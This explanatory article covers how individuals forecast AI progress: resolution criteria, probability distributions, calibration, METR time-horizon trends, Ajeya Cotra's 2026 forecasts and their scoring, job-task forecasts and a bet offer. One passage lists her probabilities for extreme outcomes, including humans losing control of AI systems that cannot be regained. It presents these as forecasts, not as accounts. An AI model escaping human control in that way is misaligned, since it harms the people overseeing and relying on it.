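# How individuals forecast AI progress: trend estimates, bets, scenarios and the influence of other forecasters

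## What is a personal forecast of AI progress, and what makes it checkable?

A personal forecast of AI progress is one person's stated expectation of what AI systems will be able to do, or what effects they will have, by some future date. Researchers, company heads, bloggers and hobbyists publish such expectations, and many people who publish nothing still act on one when they choose a degree or plan their savings. These expectations are usually called AI timelines, meaning a person's probabilities for when AI will reach stated levels of capability. Those levels may range from a score on a test to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

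A personal forecast is made by one person, who can explain the reasoning behind it and who takes the credit or the blame. Groups also make forecasts, through expert panels, which typically report the median of specialists' answers, and prediction markets, where people bet on an outcome and the price is used to estimate its probability.

### From a claim to a forecast

Nobody could ever show that the claim "AI will soon do most programming" had failed, because "soon" sets no deadline. "Most" could also refer to lines of code, hours of work or finished products, and "programming" may or may not include deciding what to build.

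In March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told an interviewer that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code within three to six months. He gave an event and a deadline, but didn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published about seven months later by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had to settle both points before judging the forecast. Its author chose the most charitable reading, that Amodei meant only Anthropic's code, and counted lines merged into code that other employees might use. On that count the author guessed that AI wrote around 50 percent of the code across the company. Including throwaway, single-use scripts would have brought the share closer to 90 percent. Amodei also gave no probability, so the author took "three to six months" to suggest even odds at about four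 and a half months and perhaps 65 percent by six months.

Other judges used different rules. Jessica Taylor's yearly review, *2025 in AI predictions*, marked Amodei's claim false and rejected the number of lines as a relevant measure. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a blog post, revisited the claim exactly a year later and found that 90 percent was probably true by then, if not too low, for code in general, with the reservation that much of this code would never have existed without AI. Redwood's rules count such extra code if an employee might have written something like it. These verdicts differ mostly because the judges counted different things on different days. In between, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, put the AI-written share across the company at "pretty much 100%". If Cherny was counting what Redwood counted,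 Amodei's forecast was several months early but otherwise right.

Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether a prediction came true, and they belong in the forecast from the start. With them, the opening claim might read:

> By 31 December 2028, at least three of the five largest US software companies by revenue will have stated in an official publication that AI wrote over 90 percent of the lines of code they merged during a full quarter. Lines that a person edited afterwards count as AI-written. A company that publishes no figure counts as a no. The forecast probability is 55 percent.

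The sentence is awkward, and its subject has changed slightly. It is now about what companies publish, because a stranger can look that up, so the 55 percent has to account for the chance that AI does write the code but the companies don't disclose it. Making a forecast more precise often has these drawbacks. Redwood's author made a related complaint about the code claim itself, that nobody knows how to convert the share of lines written by AI into how much faster engineers work, which is what most people want to know.

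Taylor's collection has examples of both kinds. Elon Musk's statement that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year" was rated "mostly false", with a note that the uneven abilities of current systems make it hard to judge. Aidan McLau's forecast was easy to judge. He gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem (one of a short list of famous open questions in mathematics) during 2025, and none did. Guive Assadi gave a chance of under 30 percent that US unemployment stays above 10 percent for any six months in the next five years. This is only an upper limit, so 2 percent and 29 percent would both fit it. Where no statistic exists, forecasters can name a person to judge the outcome. Michael Druggan and another commentator bet $1,000 on whether the mathematician who posts as @littmath will say, on 31 December 2030,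 that AI has produced any interesting mathematical research.

A forecast's criteria also have to work when the measure they rely on changes. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, publishes a widely followed figure called the time horizon, in units of human working time. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, from about 2 hours 17 minutes to roughly three and a half hours, although the model itself had not changed. A prediction that GPT-5 would pass three hours would be wrong on the old tasks but right on the new ones. The rules for *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, cover this case. If METR releases a clear successor of comparable difficulty, the question is settled using the updated tasks. METR has since published another update,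 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so someone now has to judge whether the difficulty is comparable.

### One number, three numbers, or a curve

The simplest forecast is a probability for a yes/no event, as in the example above. For a quantity, such as a company's revenue next December, a forecaster more often gives a median, the value they think the result is equally likely to land above or below. A median alone doesn't show how unsure the person is, so careful forecasters add a 20th and an 80th percentile. Someone who answers "$60 billion, $90 billion, $150 billion" thinks there is a one in five chance that revenue ends up below $60 billion, a one in five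 chance that it ends up above $150 billion, and a three in five chance that it lands between them. The upper gap is wider because a quantity that grows by multiplication can end up further above the median than below it.

The fullest forecast of an event's date is a distribution, which divides 100 percentage points among all the years in which the event might happen and "never". Here is an invented example for an AI milestone, as a forecaster might write it at the end of 2026.

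| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 6% |
| 2028 | 14% | 20% |
| 2029 | 11% | 31% |
| 2030 | 9% | 40% |
| 2031 | 7% | 47% |
| 2032 | 6% | 53% |
| 2033 | 5% | 58% |
| 2034 | 4% | 62% |
| 2035 | 3% | 65% |
| After 2035, or never | 35% | 100% |

The most likely single year, the mode, is 2028. The median is 2032, the year in which the running total passes 50. The gap comes from the long tail: no late year is likely taken alone, but there are a great many of them. This forecaster can call 2028 the likeliest year and still expect, at four to one, that 2028 will end without the milestone. (An average date is no help here, since any weight on "never" leaves it undefined.)

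Suppose 2028 ends without the predicted event and the forecaster learns nothing else. The remaining 80 points now make up all of the probability, so the median falls where the count from 2029 onwards reaches half of that, or 40. This happens during 2034, two years later than the original median, although the forecaster has not changed their mind about anything.

Published timelines have this lopsided shape. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, defines AGI as AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 percent chance by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. His "modal scenario", the one he finds most likely, has AGI in 2031. Any one of those dates alone would give a poor idea of what he believes. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, explained the terms mode and median in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts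 have changed since AI 2027* after several newspapers had compared the group's old mode with its new median.

### What people forecast

Epoch AI, a research institute, describes a public survey of forecasts for 2025 in which about half the questions concerned benchmarks and the rest real-world effects such as revenue. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can compare models or check whether a benchmark forecast was right. One person in Taylor's collection expected a score of 75 percent on the test Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, but Taylor gives the high score as 37.2 percent.

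METR's 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced in 2025, turns benchmark results into a unit that people can picture. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. For most tasks METR pays professionals to do the work and times them, then has the model attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the next step: a logistic curve, fitted for each model, gives the probability of success for each human task length *t*. In the standard form,

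$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b\log t)}}$$

and the horizon is the *t* at which this equals one half, that is, where *a* = *b* log *t*. The result describes how hard a task the model can manage, mostly in software. It does not describe how long the model can work unattended, and models usually finish much faster than people do.

METR's time horizon estimates are very uncertain. One of the original paper's main authors, in a note for METR (2026), pointed out that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, 4 hours 49 minutes, had a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, so a prediction of "24 hours by December" could not be reliably resolved on that suite. Increases by the same factor can also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity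 of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and found the tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that horizons on real research work are far shorter than the benchmark suggests. A forecast of the time horizon is therefore a forecast of METR's measurement, and its implications for office work have to be assessed separately.

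Revenue forecasts are usually about annualized revenue, which is a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a year. People like this measure because it reflects what customers will pay for, which benchmark scores do not.

The automation of AI research matters to forecasters because AI that speeds up its own development would change every other trend, but it is also the hardest of these quantities to define precisely. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises a METR investigation from November 2026. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Employees who used the company's best internal model rated themselves on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A question about "how much AI speeds up AI research" could be resolved using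 either figure, so its criteria have to specify which one.

### What the probability commits a person to

Probability forecasts have to be judged over many questions. If a forecaster gives an event a 70 percent chance and it doesn't happen, that alone doesn't show a mistake, because about three in ten such forecasts should fail. A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that their 80 percent predictions come true about 80 percent of the time and their 90 percent ranges miss about one answer in ten. Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. Someone who knows that about a third of such questions resolve yes can answer 33 percent to all of them and be well calibrated, without showing which events are more likely than others. Scoring rules therefore also reward forecasters for giving probabilities closer to 0 or 100 percent when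 they have grounds to.

A stated probability can also express either an independent impression or an all-things-considered view, a distinction Aird (2021) draws in *Independent impressions*. An independent impression is what a person would believe from the evidence and arguments they have examined, including other people's arguments, without giving weight to the fact that others hold a view. An all-things-considered view also gives weight to that fact. For example, Aird's independent impression is that an unrecoverable dystopia may plausibly be more likely than human extinction. Few people who have thought hard about such risks seem to agree, which he takes as a sign that he may be missing something, so his all-things-considered view is closer to theirs. He bases his career decisions on his all-things-considered view but still reports his independent impression, labelled as such, because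 a community in which everyone reports only all-things-considered views can end up counting the same few judgements many times.

With timelines, a person might get a median of 2031 from their own analysis, know that several forecasters they respect say 2037, and plan for 2034. A listener who hears only "my median is 2034" can't tell whether that date already takes other forecasters' views into account. Keeping the two kinds of forecast separate takes effort, and one commenter on Aird's post doubted that anyone manages it for long. The AI Futures Project uses "all-things-considered" a little differently, to mean a forecast that includes the author's corrections to a formal model. In January 2026 Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, gave an all-things-considered date for fully automated coding about a year and a half later than his own model's.

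### Why not leave it to panels and markets?

One reason to make a personal forecast is that a group's number comes without an argument. In the copy consulted here, the Manifold question mentioned above spreads its probability almost evenly over four answers, from a doubling time of under three months to one of four and a half. That is useful to know, but it won't show readers which of their own assumptions is wrong, whereas making a forecast and then checking it might. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project says it is repeating the exercise because its staff found it useful to register predictions for 2025 and compare them with events.

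People also need their own forecasts to make personal plans, because panels of forecasters aren't polled on individual household budgets. In February 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the scenario AI 2027, explained that he expected to need his money within three years because he put the chance of AGI by about then at 50 percent. Forecasts also help people find out whether they actually disagree. Alexander wrote his list after an argument with someone who had misread his views. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* first makes the company's prediction precise enough to turn out false, then argues that it probably will.

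The remaining reason is memory, and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini makes the fullest case for it. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), he observed that the field moves so fast that people forget what they thought impossible a few years earlier. Many of the people he talks to are very confident about AI's future, but he wrote that five years earlier they would have been just as confident and completely wrong. They also tend to choose claims that nothing could refute. For example, they will say that AI can never reason, but not that it will never beat a human at Go. Or they will say that it will be as smart as a PhD, but not that it will pass the PhD qualifying exam at Berkeley.

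So he published about 30 questions. Half ask for the probability of an event, and half ask for a range that the respondent is 90 percent sure will contain the answer. He defined "AI system" in advance as one that may search the internet or run programs but may not take human input. Respondents get a permanent link to their answers and, if they want it, an email reminder of them every January from 2026 to 2030.

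Even professional forecasters can lose track of their past forecasts and the reasons for them. When Lifland reconstructed his own forecasting history for the AI Futures Project, his median for AGI had moved from 2038 to 2035 during 2024, and he wrote that he had forgotten why. He had to infer Kokotajlo's 2018 median, "maybe" 2070, from a single answer of 30 percent by 2040 on a forecasting site. Losing some of the numbers and most of the reasons is an argument for writing a sentence of reasoning beside each probability.

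A forecaster who puts a specific prediction on record is easier to fault than one who stays vague. Redwood's post, which marks down Amodei's claim, raises the concern that a chief executive who reads such a review might decide it is safer to predict nothing specific. The post therefore praises Amodei for making a prediction at all, and asks for more predictions, with clearer criteria and about things that matter more than lines of code.

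## How does a person turn trends and tasks into numbers?

To forecast what AI will be able to do by next December, a person can extend a measured trend or estimate how likely AI is to manage a particular task by then. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did both in a 14 January 2026 post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her reasoning is unusually easy to follow because she later published the arithmetic behind her main forecast, revised that forecast in March and scored her task predictions in August.

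### Extending a trend

Cotra's first forecast was for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have reported by 31 December 2026. If a quantity doubles at a steady rate, then

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

where *H*₀ is the starting value, *t* is the time that has passed and *d* is the doubling time. The exponent *t*/*d* is the number of doublings. She took *H*₀ as about 5 hours, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 in round figures, and *t* as one year. That left only the doubling time to choose.

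In its original paper, METR found a doubling time of 212 days, about 7 months, across models from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, 5 hours grows to about 16 in a year, after 1.72 doublings. Cotra rounded to two doublings a year in her head and got 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 hours. Growth had possibly sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of about 40.

Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra calculated what she would have forecast from shorter stretches of the same chart. She also noticed that she had projected Opus 4.5's five-hour figure forward from New Year, though the model had come out five weeks earlier, on 24 November 2025. The last column below applies that correction to each row.

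| Period used to measure growth | Doubling time | Forecast in hours, counting from 1 January | Counting from 24 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 212 days | 16 | 19 |
| Her rule of thumb | 6 months | 20 | 23 |
| 2024–2025 | 118 days | 43 | 53 |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 | 69 |

Changing only the period used to estimate growth more than triples the result. Cotra's median of 24 hours implies a doubling time of about 5.3 months, and her 80th percentile of 40 hours implies one of 4 months. Growth at the 2025 pace would give a result above her 80th percentile, so she gave less than a one in five chance to a repeat of the year that had just ended. She concluded that she would probably have done better to use the previous year's growth instead of the previous seven years'.

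Each new release can shift an estimate based on a short window, because the window contains few models. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), written in August, put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days for 2024. A 135-day doubling time would have given a forecast of about 33 hours. By the end of the year, the figure for 2025 had fallen to Cotra's 3.5 months.

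A fast year can also have a temporary cause. *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024, but predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The argument is that a company can quickly multiply the computing it uses for reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, while this is a small part of its computing budget. Once it is a large part, it can grow little faster than the budget itself.

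Small errors in the doubling time matter too, because it is in the exponent. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-ran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and found that doubling times moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. That is reassuring about METR's method, but changing the 118-day figure by 10 percent either way still puts the one-year forecast anywhere from about 35 to 54 hours. The horizons were much less certain than the doubling times, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would matter less to Cotra's forecast, which was about the number METR would report.

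### What happened to the 24 hours

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR estimated its time horizon at about 14.5 hours on 20 February, then corrected a modelling mistake on 3 March, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and earlier models' by less, because results had become more sensitive to analysis choices as models approached the limit of the task suite (METR, 2026).

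The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and people had been timed on just five of them. The model usually had six attempts at each task, and it solved 14 of the 19 at least once and four every time.

Even starting from the seemingly low figure of 12 hours, every window in the table now gave a horizon above the January forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year. With almost eleven months left from early February, the 7-month doubling time gives about 35 hours, and the 3.5-month one gives just over 100. In March Cotra guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours on the sort of software tasks in METR's suite, if METR could measure it.

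Cotra also went that high because longer projects are easier to divide. People can't usefully split up an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the last. They can split a month-long project more easily, and they almost always split one that takes several years. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, and the horizon would then rise faster than any fixed doubling time predicts. She doubted this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

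Her colleague Tom Cunningham proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need instead of one person's hours. His example was counting the mentions of horses in *Anna Karenina*, which might take one reader ten hours and 300 readers about a minute. That task looks hard only when measured by the solo time.

The January forecast will probably be hard to score. Cotra wrote at the time that METR would need new tasks to measure even a 24-hour horizon accurately, and that these would change the mix somewhat, which she was "not thinking too hard about". In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues introduced longer tasks and warned in the title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". As worded, Cotra's forecast is for the longest horizon METR has reported, so a figure from the new tasks should count, though part of any rise would then come from the change of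 tasks. She also foresaw that METR might be unable to put a bound on the horizon, and placed that outcome at her 80th percentile. But an upper bound may be missing only because METR has too few long tasks, so its absence doesn't show that the true horizon is 40 hours.

The kind of work matters even more than the trend window. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports much shorter horizons on the company's own research tasks. Agents' estimated success rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that would take four to eight hours, so the 50% horizon was still a few hours at most. Success also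 varied by type of task, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

### An index, revenue and polls

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks, 37 when Cotra wrote, into one number. At that time the leading model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154, and the top score had been rising by 15.5 points a year. This trend adds a fixed amount each year instead of multiplying, so one more year gives 154 + 15.5 = 169.5. Cotra's median was 169. Epoch AI's September page on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra listed its score as 167. At the same rate, the top score would rise about five more points in the remaining four months of the year and end a little above her median. Newer models have since taken the top places.

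Cotra forecast the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for December 2026. She started from $30.5 billion in December 2025 and gave a median of $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th percentile of $300 billion. She described this as roughly a fivefold increase, but $110 billion is about 3.6 times $30.5 billion, and five times would be about $152 billion. Readers can spot the inconsistency because she wrote down both the multiple and the result.

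The latest figures total about $135 billion before counting xAI, which is already above her median. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, attributed its end-of-July figure to a single source. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, relied on unnamed sources in late September. The two reports cover different months and neither company had confirmed its figure, but the December total would be below $110 billion only if revenue fell or the reports were badly wrong.

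Revenue was also her least accurate forecast the year before. In December 2024, she and about 420 other people answered a survey of AI forecasts for 2025. She predicted $17 billion, and the actual figure was $30.5 billion. She thinks she multiplied the survey's baseline of about $4.5 billion, but a friend found that the true baseline was nearer $6.4 billion. Applying the same multiple to that baseline gives about $24 billion, so roughly half of her error came from the starting value, *H*₀, and half from the growth rate.

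She erred the other way on benchmarks, overestimating nearly all of them. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where the best score jumped from about 2 to 24 percent when OpenAI announced its o3 model a week after she had answered. If she had corrected for this record by lowering her benchmark forecasts in January 2026, she would have lowered her time-horizon forecast, which by March she already considered far too low.

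She had less of a trend to extend for polls. A recent survey had found about 4.4 percentage points more optimists than pessimists about AI, so she forecast +4 for the end of 2026 and expressed her uncertainty as a range from −10 (20th percentile) to +8 (80th percentile). Assuming no change from the latest value is a sensible default when nobody has measured a trend.

### Tasks in pairs

No chart tracks progress in planning parties or making films, so Cotra reversed the usual procedure and chose the probabilities before the events. In each of five fields, she looked for one task that she thought AI had about an 80 percent chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and another with about a 20 percent chance. She was fairly sure AI could not yet do any of the ten. If AI still can't do the easier task in a field at the end of the year, progress was probably slower than she expected, and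 if it can do the harder one, progress was probably faster.

On 13 August Planned Obsolescence (2026) carried her scores, with more than four months still to go.

| Field | Task at about 80% | Her verdict in August | Task at about 20% | Her verdict in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon, or a game as hard, as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player's win rate in the strategy game Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
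| Logistics | Organise a child's party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done, but possible this year |
| Game design | Make a two-hour story game as good as the worst that sell | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired one, or an excellent story game | Not done |
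| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

The clearest result was the Olympiad, where several AI systems got perfect scores in July. In Pokémon, Claude Opus 4.7 finished one game in May after months of play, and Anthropic's newer model Fable finished another in June in about 50 hours. The mathematics paper was harder to judge. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with software-checked proofs, and Cotra at first counted the prediction as beaten. Several people then told her that AI still couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper. She had mostly been thinking about the mathematics when she set the task, so she called the prediction beaten in spirit.

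She calls a task "falsified" once AI has done it, which fits the 20 percent tasks, where she expected AI to fail. But she expected AI to do the 80 percent tasks, so when she writes that the Pokémon prediction has "already been falsified", she means that it came true early.

The wording of one task, Slay the Spire, also changed between January and August. The original required a win rate "comparable to a top player", with "some time to learn the game". The August version requires the level of a top player "who's been playing for 50 hours" and allows the AI a comparable amount of practice. This is more precise and probably easier, since top players keep improving after 50 hours. The change did not affect the verdict. One project, using software built specially for the game, won six of ten runs at the basic difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher.

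Cotra also changed how she judged the outcomes. In January she planned to settle hard-to-test cases by asking friends who understand current AI well. In August she delegated much of the scoring to two AI models, Fable and OpenAI's Sol, then reviewed their answers. Fable's answer on the children's party was that an AI had probably organised one without anybody documenting it. Sol's answer differed, and Cotra leaned towards it. Fable first scored the four-minute film as done, but when Cotra asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

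Overall, Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted, which would mean that seven months had brought the progress she expected from nine to ten and a half. This was her impression, but it can be roughly checked. Five tasks at 80 percent and five at 20 percent give an expected total of five successes by the end of the year. By 13 August, 60 percent of the forecast period had passed. If the story game and the mathematics paper both count, AI had done four tasks, or 80 percent of the expected total, which is a third faster than an even pace. If neither counts, it had done two and was behind that pace. The check is crude, since an Olympiad task can only be completed in July, but it shows that the result depends heavily on two disputed verdicts. Cotra also thought that she had set the two film tasks too close together. If AI can make a coherent four-minute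 film, it may manage a ten-minute one almost immediately, in which case the two tasks give little more information than one.

### From milestones to extreme outcomes

The January post ended with four much larger events and her probabilities for them by the end of 2026:

- AI research and development (R&D) is almost fully automated: 10 percent.
- An AI outperforms the world's leading expert in every field, at similar cost: 5 percent.
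- AI systems and their machines could keep themselves going if all humans died: 2.5 percent.
- Humans lose control of some AI systems and cannot regain it: 0.5 percent.

Cotra saw automating AI research around the middle of the year as the main route to an AI that beats every expert by December, and saw such an AI as the main route to the rest of these events. If each step could happen only through the one before it, her figures would imply an even chance of going from the first step to the second within the year, and the same chance of going from the second to the third.

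She had previously used trends to limit how soon she thought automated research could arrive. When the best horizon was two hours, a forecaster could extend the trend and argue that automated research was still years away. In March she wrote that for the first time she saw no solid trend that ruled it out soon, and that a 10 percent chance seemed about right again, though some other forecasters had thought that a bit high.

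Cotra did not think the August scores meant she should mechanically raise her probabilities. She had picked her milestone tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier than most for AI. Beating Pokémon is weak evidence that an AI can judge which experiments are worth doing, as running a research programme requires. She also recalled that people had told her in January that her forecasts were somewhat too high. The later steps in a chain can also become less likely even in a year of fast progress, because a chain that had to begin around mid-year has less time to finish if it hasn't begun by mid-August.

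The definition of the first step matters as much as the evidence, because someone who expects AI research to be automated in two years and someone who expects it in five could disagree only about what "automated" means. In another post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra separates three thresholds for automating a field. At *adequacy*, AI can make at least some progress without humans. At *parity*, removing the AI would slow the field more than removing the humans. At *supremacy*, removing the humans would speed it up. Her January definition, that sacking a leading company's whole technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25 percent, lies somewhat beyond parity. She expected adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year.

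These thresholds also help in interpreting the evidence that METR published in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found Anthropic's progress running at nearly twice its earlier rate, though the company redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Cotra's reaction that Anthropic seems to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. A doubling of speed doesn't mean that AI could do the work alone, just as tractors multiply what a farm produces but would harvest nothing without people. According to The Indian Express, human researchers were still in control at Anthropic and most of the speed-up came from using AI as an assistant. This evidence doesn't settle Cotra's 10 percent question, which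 is about what would happen if the humans left.

### Starting from one's own job

Cotra chose tasks that many people would recognise, but a forecaster can also use tasks from their own working week, where they know exactly what a good result looks like. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) used such tasks in February because benchmarks had become a poor guide to effects on jobs. OpenAI's GDPval, for example, tests models on realistic tasks from many occupations. GPT-5.2 had already matched human experts on it, with little visible effect on the economy.

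The author spent 30 to 60 minutes getting AI agents to attempt each of three tasks, noted where they failed, and then predicted when agents would succeed. Success meant a result the author would use.

| Task | What happened in February | By the end of 2026 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for a complex economic model | Working site, wrong results, missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
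| Write a newsletter article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | So many small errors that rewriting was easier | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Main text copied to one site, footnotes invented | 10% | Mid-2028 |

For the website, the author began with METR's trend, which suggested that AI could complete tasks of about one day by December. The website would take a person familiar with the economic model several days, so the author judged success possible but less likely than not. The author then lowered the estimate to 10 percent because the model was prone to numerical errors that take many rounds of checking to find.

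A general trend needs adjusting to the work in question, as with the article-moving task, which takes the author about two hours. METR had found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when a model must operate a computer by looking at the screen, though they grew at about the same rate. That reduces a five-hour horizon to between 3 and 7.5 minutes. Reaching two hours then takes between four and a little over five doublings. At two doublings a year, even odds fall between early and late 2028, which is consistent with the author's estimate of mid-2028.

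Writing had no such trend, so the author weighed arguments on both sides and called the method "vibes-based forecasting". Models had improved at prose, and some of the failures came from poor data analysis, which should improve with coding. But companies have more to gain from automating programming, which has about 1.7 million US jobs at a median salary of $133,000, than from automating writing, which has around 350,000 jobs at roughly half that pay. Good writing is also harder to score automatically, and so harder to train for. The author found these last two arguments stronger.

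The low figures for 2026 look reasonable so far. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real Epoch work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee. Hong's tasks may not match the three from February, so the result supports the general picture but can't be used to score the figures.

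A personal test like this is easy to repeat, and it reveals failures that no benchmark designer would think of, such as an agent about to publish a garbled draft. But its results depend on one person's standards and skill, and the author admits that heavier AI users might have done better with the same models.

These dates are for tasks. The author expected AI to do large parts of the work between 2027 and 2029, but expected the job itself to last a handful of years beyond that. When AI takes over one part of a job, the person moves to work that AI still does badly. For example, Epoch's staff prepare questions for podcast guests. If AI learns to write better questions, the hard part becomes understanding the answers and following up during the conversation. People often can't name such obstacles until they meet them, so a forecaster who lists a job's tasks and estimates when AI will be able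 to do the last one will tend to predict the job's end too early.

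## What does a bet offer reveal about what the bettor believes?

When Cotra gives a 10 percent chance that AI research will be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, her readers have to take her word for it. She would lose no money by writing 10 percent if she believed the chance was 3 or 30 percent. A person who offers to bet risks money on a probability, and anyone who knows the odds can calculate which beliefs would make the offer worthwhile, though these usually span a wide range.

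### The break-even probability

Suppose someone risks *a* dollars to win *b* dollars, and thinks they will win with probability *p*. Their expected gain is

$$pb - (1-p)a$$

which is above zero when

$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

A bettor's break-even probability is the amount they risk divided by the sum of that amount and the amount they could win. Someone who risks $100 to win $300 needs more than a 25 percent chance of winning to expect a profit. The person on the other side, who risks $300 to win $100, needs more than a 75 percent chance. The two figures always add up to 100 percent, so if both people care only about expected money, they will bet only when their probabilities for the event lie on opposite sides of the break-even point.

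An offer therefore puts a bound on the bettor's belief but doesn't reveal the exact probability. The person risking $100 to win $300 may think the chance of winning is 26 percent or 99 percent. Bettors also have a reason to hide their estimate, since they profit more from better odds.

A forecaster who wants to be understood can narrow the range of probabilities a bet implies by offering to take either side. For example, if a ticket pays $100 when an event happens, someone willing to buy it for $30 or sell it for $40 has placed their probability between 30 and 40 percent.

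### Seven milestones

In April 2022 a post on the forum LessWrong claimed a more than 30 percent chance that AI would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" in three to seven years. It urged leaders of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, to sound the alarm. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this strongly overstated and feared that it would lead to something hasty. In reply, Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of these seven things would happen by a deadline:

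- An AI scores above 80 percent on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.
- A company trains one model using more than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or using hardware that would cost $1 billion at cloud-computing prices.
- An AI scores above 90 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- An AI solves over 80 percent of the competition-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each.
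- An AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- A robot reliably washes dishes, unloads the dishwasher and stacks the dishes in a cabinet, breaking none and taking less than 120 percent of the time a person takes.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026, or 3:1 odds in their own favour for 1 January 2030.

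| Deadline | They risk | They win | Chance of at most one milestone that they need | Chance of two or more that a taker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | $1,000 | $1,000 | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| 1 January 2030 | $1,000 | $3,000 | Over 25% | Over 75% |

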